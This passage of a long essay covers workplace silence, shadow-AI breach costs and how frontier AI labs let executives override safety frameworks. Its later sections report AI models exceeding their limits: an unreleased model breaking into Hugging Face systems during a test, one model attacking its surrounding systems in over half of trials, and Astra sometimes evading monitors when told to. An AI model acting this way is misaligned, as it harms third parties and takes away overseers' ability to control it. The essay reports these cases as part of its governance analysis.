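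Someone who held back once in a 16-year job counts the same toward the 34 out of 40 as someone who holds back every week, so the figure doesn't mean that employees stay silent 85% of the time. The interviewees were also part-time business students who had volunteered for a study of speaking up. The interviews are better evidence of what people fear than of how often fear keeps them silent.

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, went further into the beliefs behind silence. An implicit voice theory is a belief, which a person takes for granted, about when speaking up is risky or out of place. Detert and Edmondson began with interviews at a large corporation, where employees held back even suggestions that would have helped the company. They then used surveys to find out how common the beliefs were and whether they helped to predict silence. From the pages' *Implicit voice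 theories* (2012), a blog summary of the paper, lists five of them. Each could stop the junior employee from reporting the alert:

- **The boss will take it personally.** The technology chief chose the chatbot herself, so a complaint about the tool will sound like a complaint about her.
- **You need solid data or a solution.** The log shows that a file went out, but he can't prove what was in it.
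- **Don't go over your boss's head.** The CISO is away, and the next person up is the technology chief.
- **Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.** The weekly security report goes to the whole department.
- **Speaking up will hurt you.** She decides who gets promoted.

Because people bring such beliefs with them, a tolerant leader may face silence that an earlier boss created. In the surveys, the beliefs helped explain silence even after the researchers controlled for other known causes. This doesn't prove that the beliefs cause silence, since people who have kept quiet may adopt a belief that excuses them.

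### Studies of security rules

Information security researchers have mostly studied ordinary employees, usually through questionnaires about their attitudes and whether they intend to follow the rules.

Several of these studies suggest that leaders' behavior matters. *A Novel Approach to the Behavioral Aspects of Cybersecurity* (Sharifi, 2023) summarizes a study by Hu and colleagues, who found that when top managers took part in security activities, employees had better attitudes toward the rules and felt that others expected them more strongly to follow them. Some of the effect came through the company's culture. Guhr and colleagues, who surveyed 322 people, linked inspiring leadership to stronger intentions both to obey the rules and to do more than they required. A chief executive who takes the same AI training as everyone else probably does some good, but neither study shows that one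 who breaks the rules does equal harm.

Researchers have paid much less attention to compliance by rank. The study in Sharifi's review that comes closest to a direct comparison is by Hovav and D'Arcy and covered more than one country. It found that higher-ranking participants in South Korea were more likely to say they would misuse information systems. This fits the seniority gap in the surveys of unapproved AI, but the study measured what people said they would do, and Sharifi reports the result only for the Korean participants.

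In another study from the review, Han and colleagues compared supervisors with the people they supervise. They tested whether employees were more willing to follow security rules when they felt their employer had kept its unwritten promises to them. The link was stronger among supervisors. This result may help a company decide how to persuade its managers, but it doesn't show which group breaks more rules.

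*Exploring the Drivers of Information Security Policy Compliance Among Contingent Employees* (Adomako, Mumuni and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterrence model in a survey of 688 temporary staff at universities in Ghana. Those who thought the university would notice a violation had a more favorable attitude to the security rules, and so did those who expected a harsh penalty. Both effects were weak by the usual standards. The influence of people whose opinion the respondents valued was slightly stronger, and sharing security knowledge among colleagues had the strongest effect.

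The study measures the chance of detection and the severity of punishment, but it leaves out the part of the model that matters most for leaders, which is the chance that detection leads to punishment. This may do little harm when the subject is a part-time lecturer, whom a university can punish without much difficulty, but it would be a serious omission for the head of the university. The sample is also odd, because 48% held doctorates although the average age was 27.

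How researchers have framed the subject helps explain the gap. *Tactics for Internal Compliance* (Foorthuis, 2012) reviews 134 publications and collects 45 tactics for getting an organization to follow its rules. It takes the viewpoint of the organization's "internal regulators", who include senior managers, and assumes that the organization sincerely wants to comply. Treating senior managers as regulators makes it easy to overlook the question of who regulates them.

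### Does power itself make people hypocrites?

Another explanation is that power changes how people think, making them stricter about other people's conduct and laxer about their own. The claim became popular through a 2010 paper in *Psychological Science*, *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, by Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky. In five experiments, they made volunteers feel powerful or powerless, for example by assigning them roles or having them recall a time when they had power. The powerful volunteers condemned cheating more severely but cheated more themselves. The pattern disappeared when volunteers thought their power was undeserved.

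Stapel's co-authorship is a serious problem. In 2011 he admitted to inventing data, and a Dutch inquiry later found fraud in dozens of his papers. The journal does not appear to have retracted this one, and a co-author's fraud elsewhere doesn't prove that its data are false. But no one should rely on it until researchers with no connection to Stapel have replicated it in a large study. Even sound results from students who spent ten minutes remembering a position of power would be weak evidence about executives who have held one for years.

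In the deterrence model, a chief executive with the same character as an analyst would still break security rules more often, because the executive gains more and risks less. The argument about enforcement therefore doesn't depend on a difference in character between leaders and their staff.

### From hospital wards to AI policies

The research gives good support to one part of the explanation, that people often fail to stop a superior even when they know something is wrong. How often they fail depends heavily on the situation, ranging from 11% to 95% in the hospital studies. The research therefore doesn't justify assuming that a CISO will always give in.

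A CISO is in some ways in an easier position than a nurse, because he usually has days to decide, a written policy to point to and colleagues to consult, as Rank and Jacobson's nurses did. But the technology chief sets his pay, whereas a doctor on the telephone doesn't set a nurse's. The harm is also harder to see. Violato and colleagues' students could watch the oxygen level fall, while a spreadsheet in someone else's chatbot account may never cause any visible damage.

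There is less evidence on what happens after someone reports a leader. None of these studies follows a complaint to a board and records whether the board punished anyone, which is one of the steps that determine the chance of punishment in the model. The hospital experiments show that people defer to a doctor, but they don't compare senior offenders with junior ones, so they don't show how much more readily the same nurses would have refused a porter.

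A fairly simple experiment could measure that difference. Researchers could show security staff at many companies the same alert about an uploaded file, tell half that an analyst uploaded it and half that the finance chief did, and ask what they would do next. The staff would probably overstate their courage, as people answering on paper did in Hofling's study. A company could get a more realistic result by running a drill without telling the security team that the alert is fake.

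## What follows inside the organization

If nobody stops the finance chief from pasting the quarterly results into a chatbot, she gets her summary and probably nothing else happens. Most of the incidents the Australian utilities described were also minor. Serious consequences are rarer, may take months to appear, and often fall on other people.

### What a leak costs

A leader's upload can do more damage than a junior employee's because leaders handle different material. An analyst might leak a customer list. The finance chief could leak results that let somebody trade the company's shares before the market knows, and the chief executive could leak draft merger terms. But a leader's upload isn't always worse. Customer lists are full of personal data, and companies often have a legal duty to report its loss. The analyst probably handles more of these lists than the chief executive.

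IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the best-known study of breach costs, doesn't sort breaches by the rank of the person responsible, so it doesn't show how much those caused by senior leaders cost. It also covers only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, which would exclude a leaked merger plan.

The report is the source of the most quoted figure on shadow AI, an extra $670,000 per breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organizations that had suffered a breach. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organizations with a high level of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with a low level or none. The $670,000 is the difference between these two averages, whether or not shadow AI played a part in the breaches. For the two averages to produce the overall average of $4.44 million, about 55% of organizations must have been in the high group, but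 only 20% reported a shadow AI incident.

News reports often describe the figure differently. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a breach costs $670,000 more if shadow AI caused it than if approved AI did. IBM's numbers for a similar comparison show a much smaller gap of $170,000. Breaches involving shadow AI averaged $4.63 million, and those through the organization's own AI models or applications averaged $4.46 million. IBM is partly to blame for the confusion, because its report labels the $670,000 "added breach cost for shadow AI".

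Other differences between the groups could produce the whole gap. Breaches in the US averaged $10.22 million, compared with about $3.7 million in the rest of the sample. If American companies made up 16% of the high group and 6% of the low group (both shares are invented), that difference alone would raise the high group's average by about $650,000 relative to the low group's, even if shadow AI added nothing to the cost of a breach. IBM acknowledges that it left some variables out of the analysis and that its sampling wasn't scientific enough to support margins of error.

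IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), the newest edition, covers breaches at 602 organizations between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the IBM report's shadow AI figures. The table below compares them with the previous year's, and its fourth row is calculated from the other three.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations reporting a shadow AI incident | 20% | 43% |
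| Average cost of breaches involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Average cost of all other breaches (calculated) | $4.39 million | $4.69 million |

By this measure, breaches involving shadow AI cost about $700,000 more than other breaches in 2026, up from $240,000 a year earlier. The older $670,000 figure is similar only by coincidence, because it compared organizations by their level of shadow AI. Neither figure shows that shadow AI caused the higher costs. IBM also studies different organizations each year, so the jump from 20% to 43% doesn't mean the same companies got worse.

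In the 2026 edition, nearly half of shadow AI incidents led to lost or compromised data and 42% disrupted operations. More than one in five organizations with such an incident paid a regulatory fine, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The figures don't show how many of these incidents began with a leader.

### Do staff copy their leaders?

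In the Cybernews survey, 59% of the 1,003 respondents used unapproved AI tools, and 57% of those users said their direct manager knew and supported it. That is about 340 people, or a third of all respondents. Another 16% of the users said their managers didn't care, according to *Shadow AI Is the Silent Data Risk Taking Over Workplaces*. EMARKETER's *Shadow AI becomes leadership’s blind spot and brand's risk* correctly reports the 57% as a share of users, while MarketingProfs quotes it as though it covered everyone in the survey.

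Many of these managers may not have been ignoring any rule. In the same survey, 23% of employees said their company had no policy on shadow AI, 16% said it actively encouraged the practice, and only 10% said it strictly prohibited it. Where a rule does exist, a manager's informal approval acts as an unrecorded exception, which the manager may have no authority to grant.

The survey also measures tolerance rather than imitation. An analyst may have started using a chatbot before she learned what her manager thought of it. To show imitation, researchers would have to find that staff broke the rule more often after they saw a leader break it.

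Research on misconduct in general makes imitation plausible. In *How low does ethical leadership flow?* (2009), Mayer, Kuenzi and colleagues surveyed 904 employees and 195 managers in 195 departments. Departments with more ethical top managers had less misconduct, and immediate supervisors connected the two. If AI rules work the same way, a chief executive's example reaches the marketing analyst mainly through her manager, which makes that third of respondents more worrying. But the study relied on questionnaires and can't rule out that well-run companies hire more honest people at every level.

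Staff can copy a leader's rule-breaking only if they know about it. If the finance chief uses a chatbot on her own phone and tells nobody, she exposes the data she enters but sets no example for her team. The developer who told LeadDev that executives were breaking the policy they had written was probably not the only employee who knew.

### What happens to security staff

Employees who object publicly often suffer for it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported losing the job, quitting under duress or being given significantly different duties. The rate among all employees who object to something at work is surely lower, because an objection that the boss accepts never becomes a fraud case. Charles Borges also left his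 job at the Social Security Administration within days of filing his complaint, in what he called an involuntary resignation.

Keeping quiet about a security problem can be worse for an employee than reporting it. In 2016 hackers stole the personal details of 57 million Uber customers and 600,000 of its drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign a nondisclosure agreement. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security because of an earlier breach, but Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, did not tell the commission about the new one. Uber fired him in 2017. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstruction of justice and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a crime that someone else committed.

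Sullivan received three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. In November it declined to rehear the case and issued an amended opinion by Judge McKeown (2025). In June 2026, Sullivan was still asking the Supreme Court to take the case, according to MLex's *Former Uber security chief pushes for US Supreme Court review of conviction* (2026). Evidence at the trial showed that Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, had known about the payment, but prosecutors never charged him.

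The case against the CISO of SolarWinds ended differently. SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks, and in 2020 it emerged that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in one of its updates. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its CISO, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge threw out most of the claims in July 2024. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 and can't bring them again. Brown paid no penalty, but he was a defendant in a fraud case for two years.

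Neither case involved AI. Both men were charged over what outsiders were told, or not told, about security, not over losing a dispute with a boss. A CISO whom the chief executive overrules on the record is therefore in a much safer legal position than one who helps hide the decision.

The SolarWinds case may still have taught CISOs to avoid putting warnings in writing. The SEC quoted warnings from Brown's own internal presentations to show that he knew about the company's weaknesses. A CISO who reads that complaint might decide to give his next warning by phone. The company would then lose the record that makes a risk acceptance useful, and the CISO would lose his best evidence that he had objected. Splunk's finding that most CISOs worry about personal liability makes this concern reasonable, but it doesn't show how many have stopped writing warnings down.

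### What happens to the leaders

Companies seldom publish disciplinary records, and surveys of shadow AI generally cover who broke the rules but not what happened to those people. Many companies couldn't provide that information anyway. In IBM's 2025 study, 37% of organizations had an AI governance policy, and 34% of those, or about one in eight of all organizations, regularly audited for unapproved AI. The two percentages fell to 32% and 29% in the 2026 edition.

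Accounting fraud offers a rough comparison. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (2008), by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, follows 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for false financial statements. Of these, 93% had lost their jobs by the end of the enforcement process. In the deterrence model, this supports a high chance of punishment, even for senior people, once a regulator or prosecutor names them. But regulators will rarely take an interest in a finance chief's chatbot account, and the study doesn't show how many offenders were never caught or were quietly forgiven.

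The CISA case reached officials outside the agency, but the acting director's move to another post doesn't look like a penalty for his uploads.

### When an override improves the rule

An override can reveal that a rule is bad. Suppose the approved chatbot can't read the finance department's spreadsheets, so the finance chief uses a banned one. The CISO asks her why, and two months later the company signs a contract for a version of the banned tool that deletes text within a day and never trains on it. An analyst might have had the same complaint for a year without getting it fixed, because she has no budget and nobody asked her.

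Discoveries of this kind sometimes end in approval. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow IT systems in which organizations shut down some of the systems they found, replaced others, and kept others under the management of either the IT department or the business unit that had set them up.

Whether the rule improves depends partly on whether the leader seeks a private exception or a change to the rule. If the finance chief gets a private exception, the rule stops inconveniencing her and she has less reason to press for a better one. It still binds the people with the least power to change it. A rule change at least gives everyone the same tool, though it also exposes everyone's data if the old rule was right.

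Some practitioners argue that strict enforcement is itself the problem. Goyal (July 2026), for example, argued in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* that bans increase the risk. Like several of the Australian interviewees, these practitioners expect staff to switch to their own phones. Staff who fear punishment may also stop asking the security team for advice. The company is then about as exposed as before but knows less about its exposure.

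In Gillespie and colleagues' global survey, 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI. Wright reports a survey in which 30% of workers hid it because they feared for their jobs. But only 6% of employees in the global survey said their employer banned generative AI, so bans can't explain most of the hiding. People may also hide their use because they want credit for the work.

Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves a company with nearly as much risk as its baseline policy. If the model is right, a ban barely reduces risk, which is a weaker claim than Goyal's. Bans also seem to work on some people, judging by the Australian operator that blocked tools early and by TrustedTech's junior employees, only about a fifth of whom said they would defy one. There is strong evidence that people get around bans, but the claim that bans make things worse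 rests mostly on the experience of people who work in security.

A ban that only junior staff obey is probably the worst arrangement. They lose a useful tool, while senior leaders still send merger plans and unpublished results outside the organization.

Organizations have options between banning unapproved AI agents and doing nothing. Canale and Soulis's detector shows the user a notice that they must acknowledge, and records the acknowledgment, but doesn't block the agent. This could work well with senior leaders, because no junior employee has to confront them and there is a record that they were told. Canale and Soulis tested whether the detector finds agents, but not whether the notice changes people's behavior. In a survey for the software company ManageEngine, 66% of employees recommended fair and practical policies and 63% recommended official tools relevant to their work, APMdigest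 reports.

### Telling correction from erosion

At first, an override that usefully corrects a rule can look identical to one that starts the rule's decline, because in both cases a leader has used a forbidden tool and nothing bad has happened. The difference appears over the following months, and a company with decent logs could measure it.

Suppose the finance department was sending 200 files a month to banned chatbots before the finance chief's override came to light. If the company then provides an approved tool and the number drops to 40, the new rule fits the work better than the old one. If nobody changes the policy and the number climbs to 400, employees are increasingly ignoring the rule. A rise that began in her own department and spread from there would be better evidence that employees were copying her than a rise everywhere at once, which might only reflect the growing popularity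 of AI. The company should also run an anonymous survey, because the logs miss personal phones and a fall in logged uploads could mean that people had switched to their phones.

The security team's behavior is another sign. If it used to contact the sender after 60% of alerts and now does so after 20%, enforcement has weakened even though the policy hasn't changed. Breaking that figure down by rank would show whether the drop applies to everyone or only to vice presidents. The company could also break down its responses to exception requests by rank, since a CISO who hasn't refused a senior person in a year may no longer feel able to.

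Samsung's reversal resembles a correction in several ways, including the trial, the training requirement, and access that extends far beyond the executives who wanted it. Outsiders would need to know how much sensitive material staff uploaded before and after June 2026 to judge whether the new rule protects Samsung's data as well as the ban did.

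## Who may set aside a safety rule at a frontier AI lab

A frontier AI lab writes its own safety framework, including the rules on who may depart from it. A chief executive who wants to release a risky model may therefore not need to break any rule to do so.

### One threshold, from test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

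OpenAI classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's instruction for such a model is to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

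Astra was the first model to cross this threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had Critical capability.

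OpenAI needed safeguards against criminals using the model and against the model taking harmful actions on its own. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently done so during a test, breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, isolated its research computers more strictly and expanded its monitoring. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. OpenAI resumed smaller training runs under the new controls and restarted its largest one on August 28.

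In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task. Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and released the model on September 3. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

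OpenAI sets a target for each safeguard, but no formula settles the final question of whether the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Somebody had to judge that a 91.5% refusal rate, backed by other safeguards, was good enough and that the weakness in monitoring was tolerable. Neither of the September announcements names that person.

### The final say at OpenAI

Under the framework, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the decision. Staff first test the model and report on its capabilities. If it has crossed a threshold, they also report what safeguards are in place, how well they work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews this material and can recommend releasing the model, running more tests or strengthening the safeguards.

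Leadership may reject the group's recommendation. It can also decide without the group, and OpenAI states this explicitly so that the group can't "filibuster" a release by never finishing its review.

The group also depends on the leaders it advises. They appoint its members for one-year terms, decide whether to reappoint them, and pick the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. When OpenAI published the framework, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted that it doesn't identify the members. A member who opposes a release, like a CISO who opposes the technology chief, may be opposing people with power over their position.

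A chief executive who can overrule the safety advisory group has less need to pressure it, because they can reject its advice and take responsibility for the decision. Pressure is useful mainly to a chief executive who wants the record to show that the safety staff agreed.

The written record matters, but it may be incomplete. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. For major releases, the company also publishes its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks necessary. But the framework doesn't require leaders to record why they rejected a recommendation, or to tell the public that they rejected it.

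Leadership also controls the text of the framework. The advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same process as one about a release. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, with Astra close to release, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

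OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting its legal obligations in California and the European Union, has tighter rules for changes. The legal department runs the process, and the company must publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. The company also presents such changes to a committee of the board "for oversight", but does not need the committee's approval.

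### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that early versions contained a firmer promise, to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, with version 3.0.

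The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own.

Once a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research, the company recommends that labs make sure even malicious insiders with the fullest access can't get much help from the model in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

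But that recommendation is for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including worrying behavior by insiders. The logs could show that a chief executive had bypassed a rule, but they would do less to deter one who expected no punishment.

Anthropic has also made some of its own plans less binding. It publishes safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and promises to grade its progress in public. It doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments, so missing one may embarrass the company but wouldn't break a rule.

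Before Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision on a release. The board had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that Anthropic created to help oversee the company. Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. Table entries that mention version 2.2, the last version before the rewrite, describe the older arrangements.

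| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 15, 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 8, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Testing staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic, in Risk Reports that outsiders may review |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) |
| Can the decider reject advice? | Yes, and can also act without it | Yes (version 2.2) |
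| Who is told | A board committee, which can demand reports | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through regular briefings |
| What record remains | The group's reasoning and the published reasons for a major release | Published Risk Reports, with redactions |
| Who can change the text | Leadership, after the group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Trust (version 2.2) |

At OpenAI, the people who find a rule inconvenient can rewrite it themselves unless the board steps in, while their counterparts at Anthropic had to persuade the board to approve a change first. Persuading the board may not be very hard, since directors often rely on executives to explain technical questions.

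### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, on April 17, 2026. The framework requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case before the lab can release a model widely, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The governance body can stop a release by withholding approval, which OpenAI's advisory group can't do.

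The value of that power depends on who sits on the body. If its members are the executives who want the release, they are giving themselves permission. A review of the new version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several changes but called the governance section thin. It found that the framework still relied on the lab's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

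Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, replaced the company's *Frontier AI Framework* in April 2026. The older framework divided the work into planning, evaluating and mitigating, and deciding. Under its version 1.1, findings from any stage could go to a central review involving senior decision-makers. Involving them early could stop a dangerous project before people spent a year on it, but it could also let testers know which result their bosses hoped for.

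xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated June 30, sorts a model's behavior into three groups: how easily people can abuse it, whether it has worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and whether it has abilities with both good and harmful uses, such as hacking. These categories help testers decide what to look for. They don't settle who may release a model that does badly.

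### If a competitor skips the safeguards

If a rival lab releases a model that will help anyone break into a power company's network, an attacker can use it even if OpenAI's model refuses to help. The refusal may then mostly inconvenience the power company's own security staff, who want to find the weak points before attackers do.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its own requirements for a kind of capability if another developer releases a High or Critical system of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

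OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but the condition only partly succeeds. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, three careful labs are at 9, and a fourth lab releases a comparable model at 3. If the three careful labs all have OpenAI's clause, the condition lets each of them drop to 4. The race stops there, but the least careful lab has in effect set the standard for everyone.

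The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent some of this. Three additional models with weak protections, perhaps with far more users than the fourth lab's, could raise the risk considerably. But each lab would assess only its own contribution, which might look small beside the existing danger, and OpenAI makes that assessment itself.

In an ordinary release review, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models, and what is publicly known about their safeguards, when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI must make an announcement when it adjusts its requirements under the competitor clause, but that duty doesn't clearly apply when a rival's model is just one reason the group finds existing safeguards sufficient.

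Anthropic has promised to follow its stricter industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI, by contrast, needs evidence that a rival is careless before it relaxes its standard. So when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, which must be fairly common, OpenAI must still meet its higher standard, but Anthropic's promise doesn't apply.

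Anthropic argues that a lab that pauses alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this hadn't yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

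It is reasonable to argue that a lab that falls far behind will have less influence over the technology. But every lab can make this argument at once, each citing the others' behavior as its reason. The people who judge whether competitors are careful enough also have a strong commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 suggest that a leading lab can slow down by itself for a few weeks, though stopping for a year would be much harder.

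### Above the chief executive

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair in 2024, when Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, left the committee. The full board can reverse a decision, including one made by the chief executive, or order a different course.

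The directors may not find out about a disagreement in time to act. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes", but doesn't require leadership to get its approval before a release or to alert it after rejecting the advisory group's advice. The directors might learn of a disagreement by asking, or from a member of the group who bypassed the chief executive, though research on workplace silence suggests many people would hesitate to do that. Even if OpenAI then withdraws a model that runs on its own servers, it can't undo an attack already carried out with it.

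Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works mainly through the board. When the company set up the Trust, it gave the trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, the power to elect some of the directors, and eventually a majority. This gives them influence over the people who supervise the chief executive, but electing directors is a slow way to affect a particular release.

In April 2026 the trustees got some more immediate powers. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), they can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewer, and they receive regular briefings. Their approval matters because the company could otherwise choose a lenient reviewer. These powers help the trustees learn about a risk but don't allow them to stop a release.

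### What the frameworks allow openly

OpenAI's framework explicitly lists "accepting any residual risks" among leadership's responsibilities. It also permits changes to the rules, and the competitor clause works like a standing exception for a whole type of capability.

Anthropic's policy also permits risk acceptance, since the company explains in its Risk Reports whether it believes a model's benefits justify the risks. It has changed its rules often, with five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some of these changes were minor, and the April one strengthened the Trust. Anthropic records what it changed, so outsiders can compare the versions. Version 3.0 turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations, so Anthropic can forgo them without an exception.

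At Google DeepMind, approving a safety case that leaves some risk amounts to accepting that risk. The lab has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and Meta also expects to revise its own.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic permits violations. OpenAI promises to investigate reports of noncompliance and correct any noncompliance it confirms. Anthropic has a reporting policy that protects employees from retaliation and lets them ask informally whether something might be a breach. These procedures are useful if somebody skips a required test, but much less useful to an employee who thinks the chief executive has accepted too much risk, because accepting risk is part of the chief executive's job.

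### Why leave the decision with executives?

Someone has to weigh the dangers of releasing a model against those of withholding it. Holding Astra back would have made criminal misuse less likely, but it would also have denied the model to people who find and repair security flaws. Like overcautious security staff anywhere, a safety group with an absolute veto could block every difficult case and never take the blame for the harm caused by the delay.

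A single decision-maker is also easier to hold responsible. When six departments must all agree, each can blame the other five after a disaster. And if a released model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, a chief executive can act without waiting for a committee to meet.

These are good reasons for letting executives decide, but weaker ones for letting them decide unchecked, because nobody can really answer for the worst harms that could result. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A board could fire the chief executive afterward, but that would do nothing for the victims. The company would also earn revenue from the release before any harm occurred, which gives its leaders a reason to be optimistic about a risk that may never materialize.

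The board needs to hear about a serious disagreement while it can still stop the release. Under OpenAI's framework, the board can intervene, but it depends largely on leadership and the safety staff to tell directors when they should.

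## What lab leaders have done with their own safety rules

There are only a few public cases of AI lab leaders bypassing their own lab's safety rules. Those cases are known from former employees, leaks to reporters and documents the labs publish. In several, people still dispute what happened or whether a rule applied.

### Three cases before 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before the public could use them. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a former OpenAI researcher's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that it had and that the board had approved the test only afterward. The test violated the review requirement, though it isn't clear whether a senior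 executive or a product team decided to run it.

The second case concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, excerpted in The Wall Street Journal in 2025, chief executive Sam Altman told technology chief Mira Murati that the legal department had said the model didn't need the board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied telling Altman this. It could have been a misunderstanding, but if it wasn't, Altman was claiming an exemption that nobody had granted. The closest OpenAI came to a reply was in March 2024, before the excerpt appeared, when it announced that an outside law firm had found that concerns about product safety were not why the board had briefly fired Altman.

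In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week so that the model could launch on time that May. Some of them told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The staff finished the tests, so the pressure was about how quickly they did them. There's no public evidence that anyone changed a result.

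### Anthropic's two rewrites

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed the security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The standard concerns the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic had promised strong protection against most kinds of attacker. The new text excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

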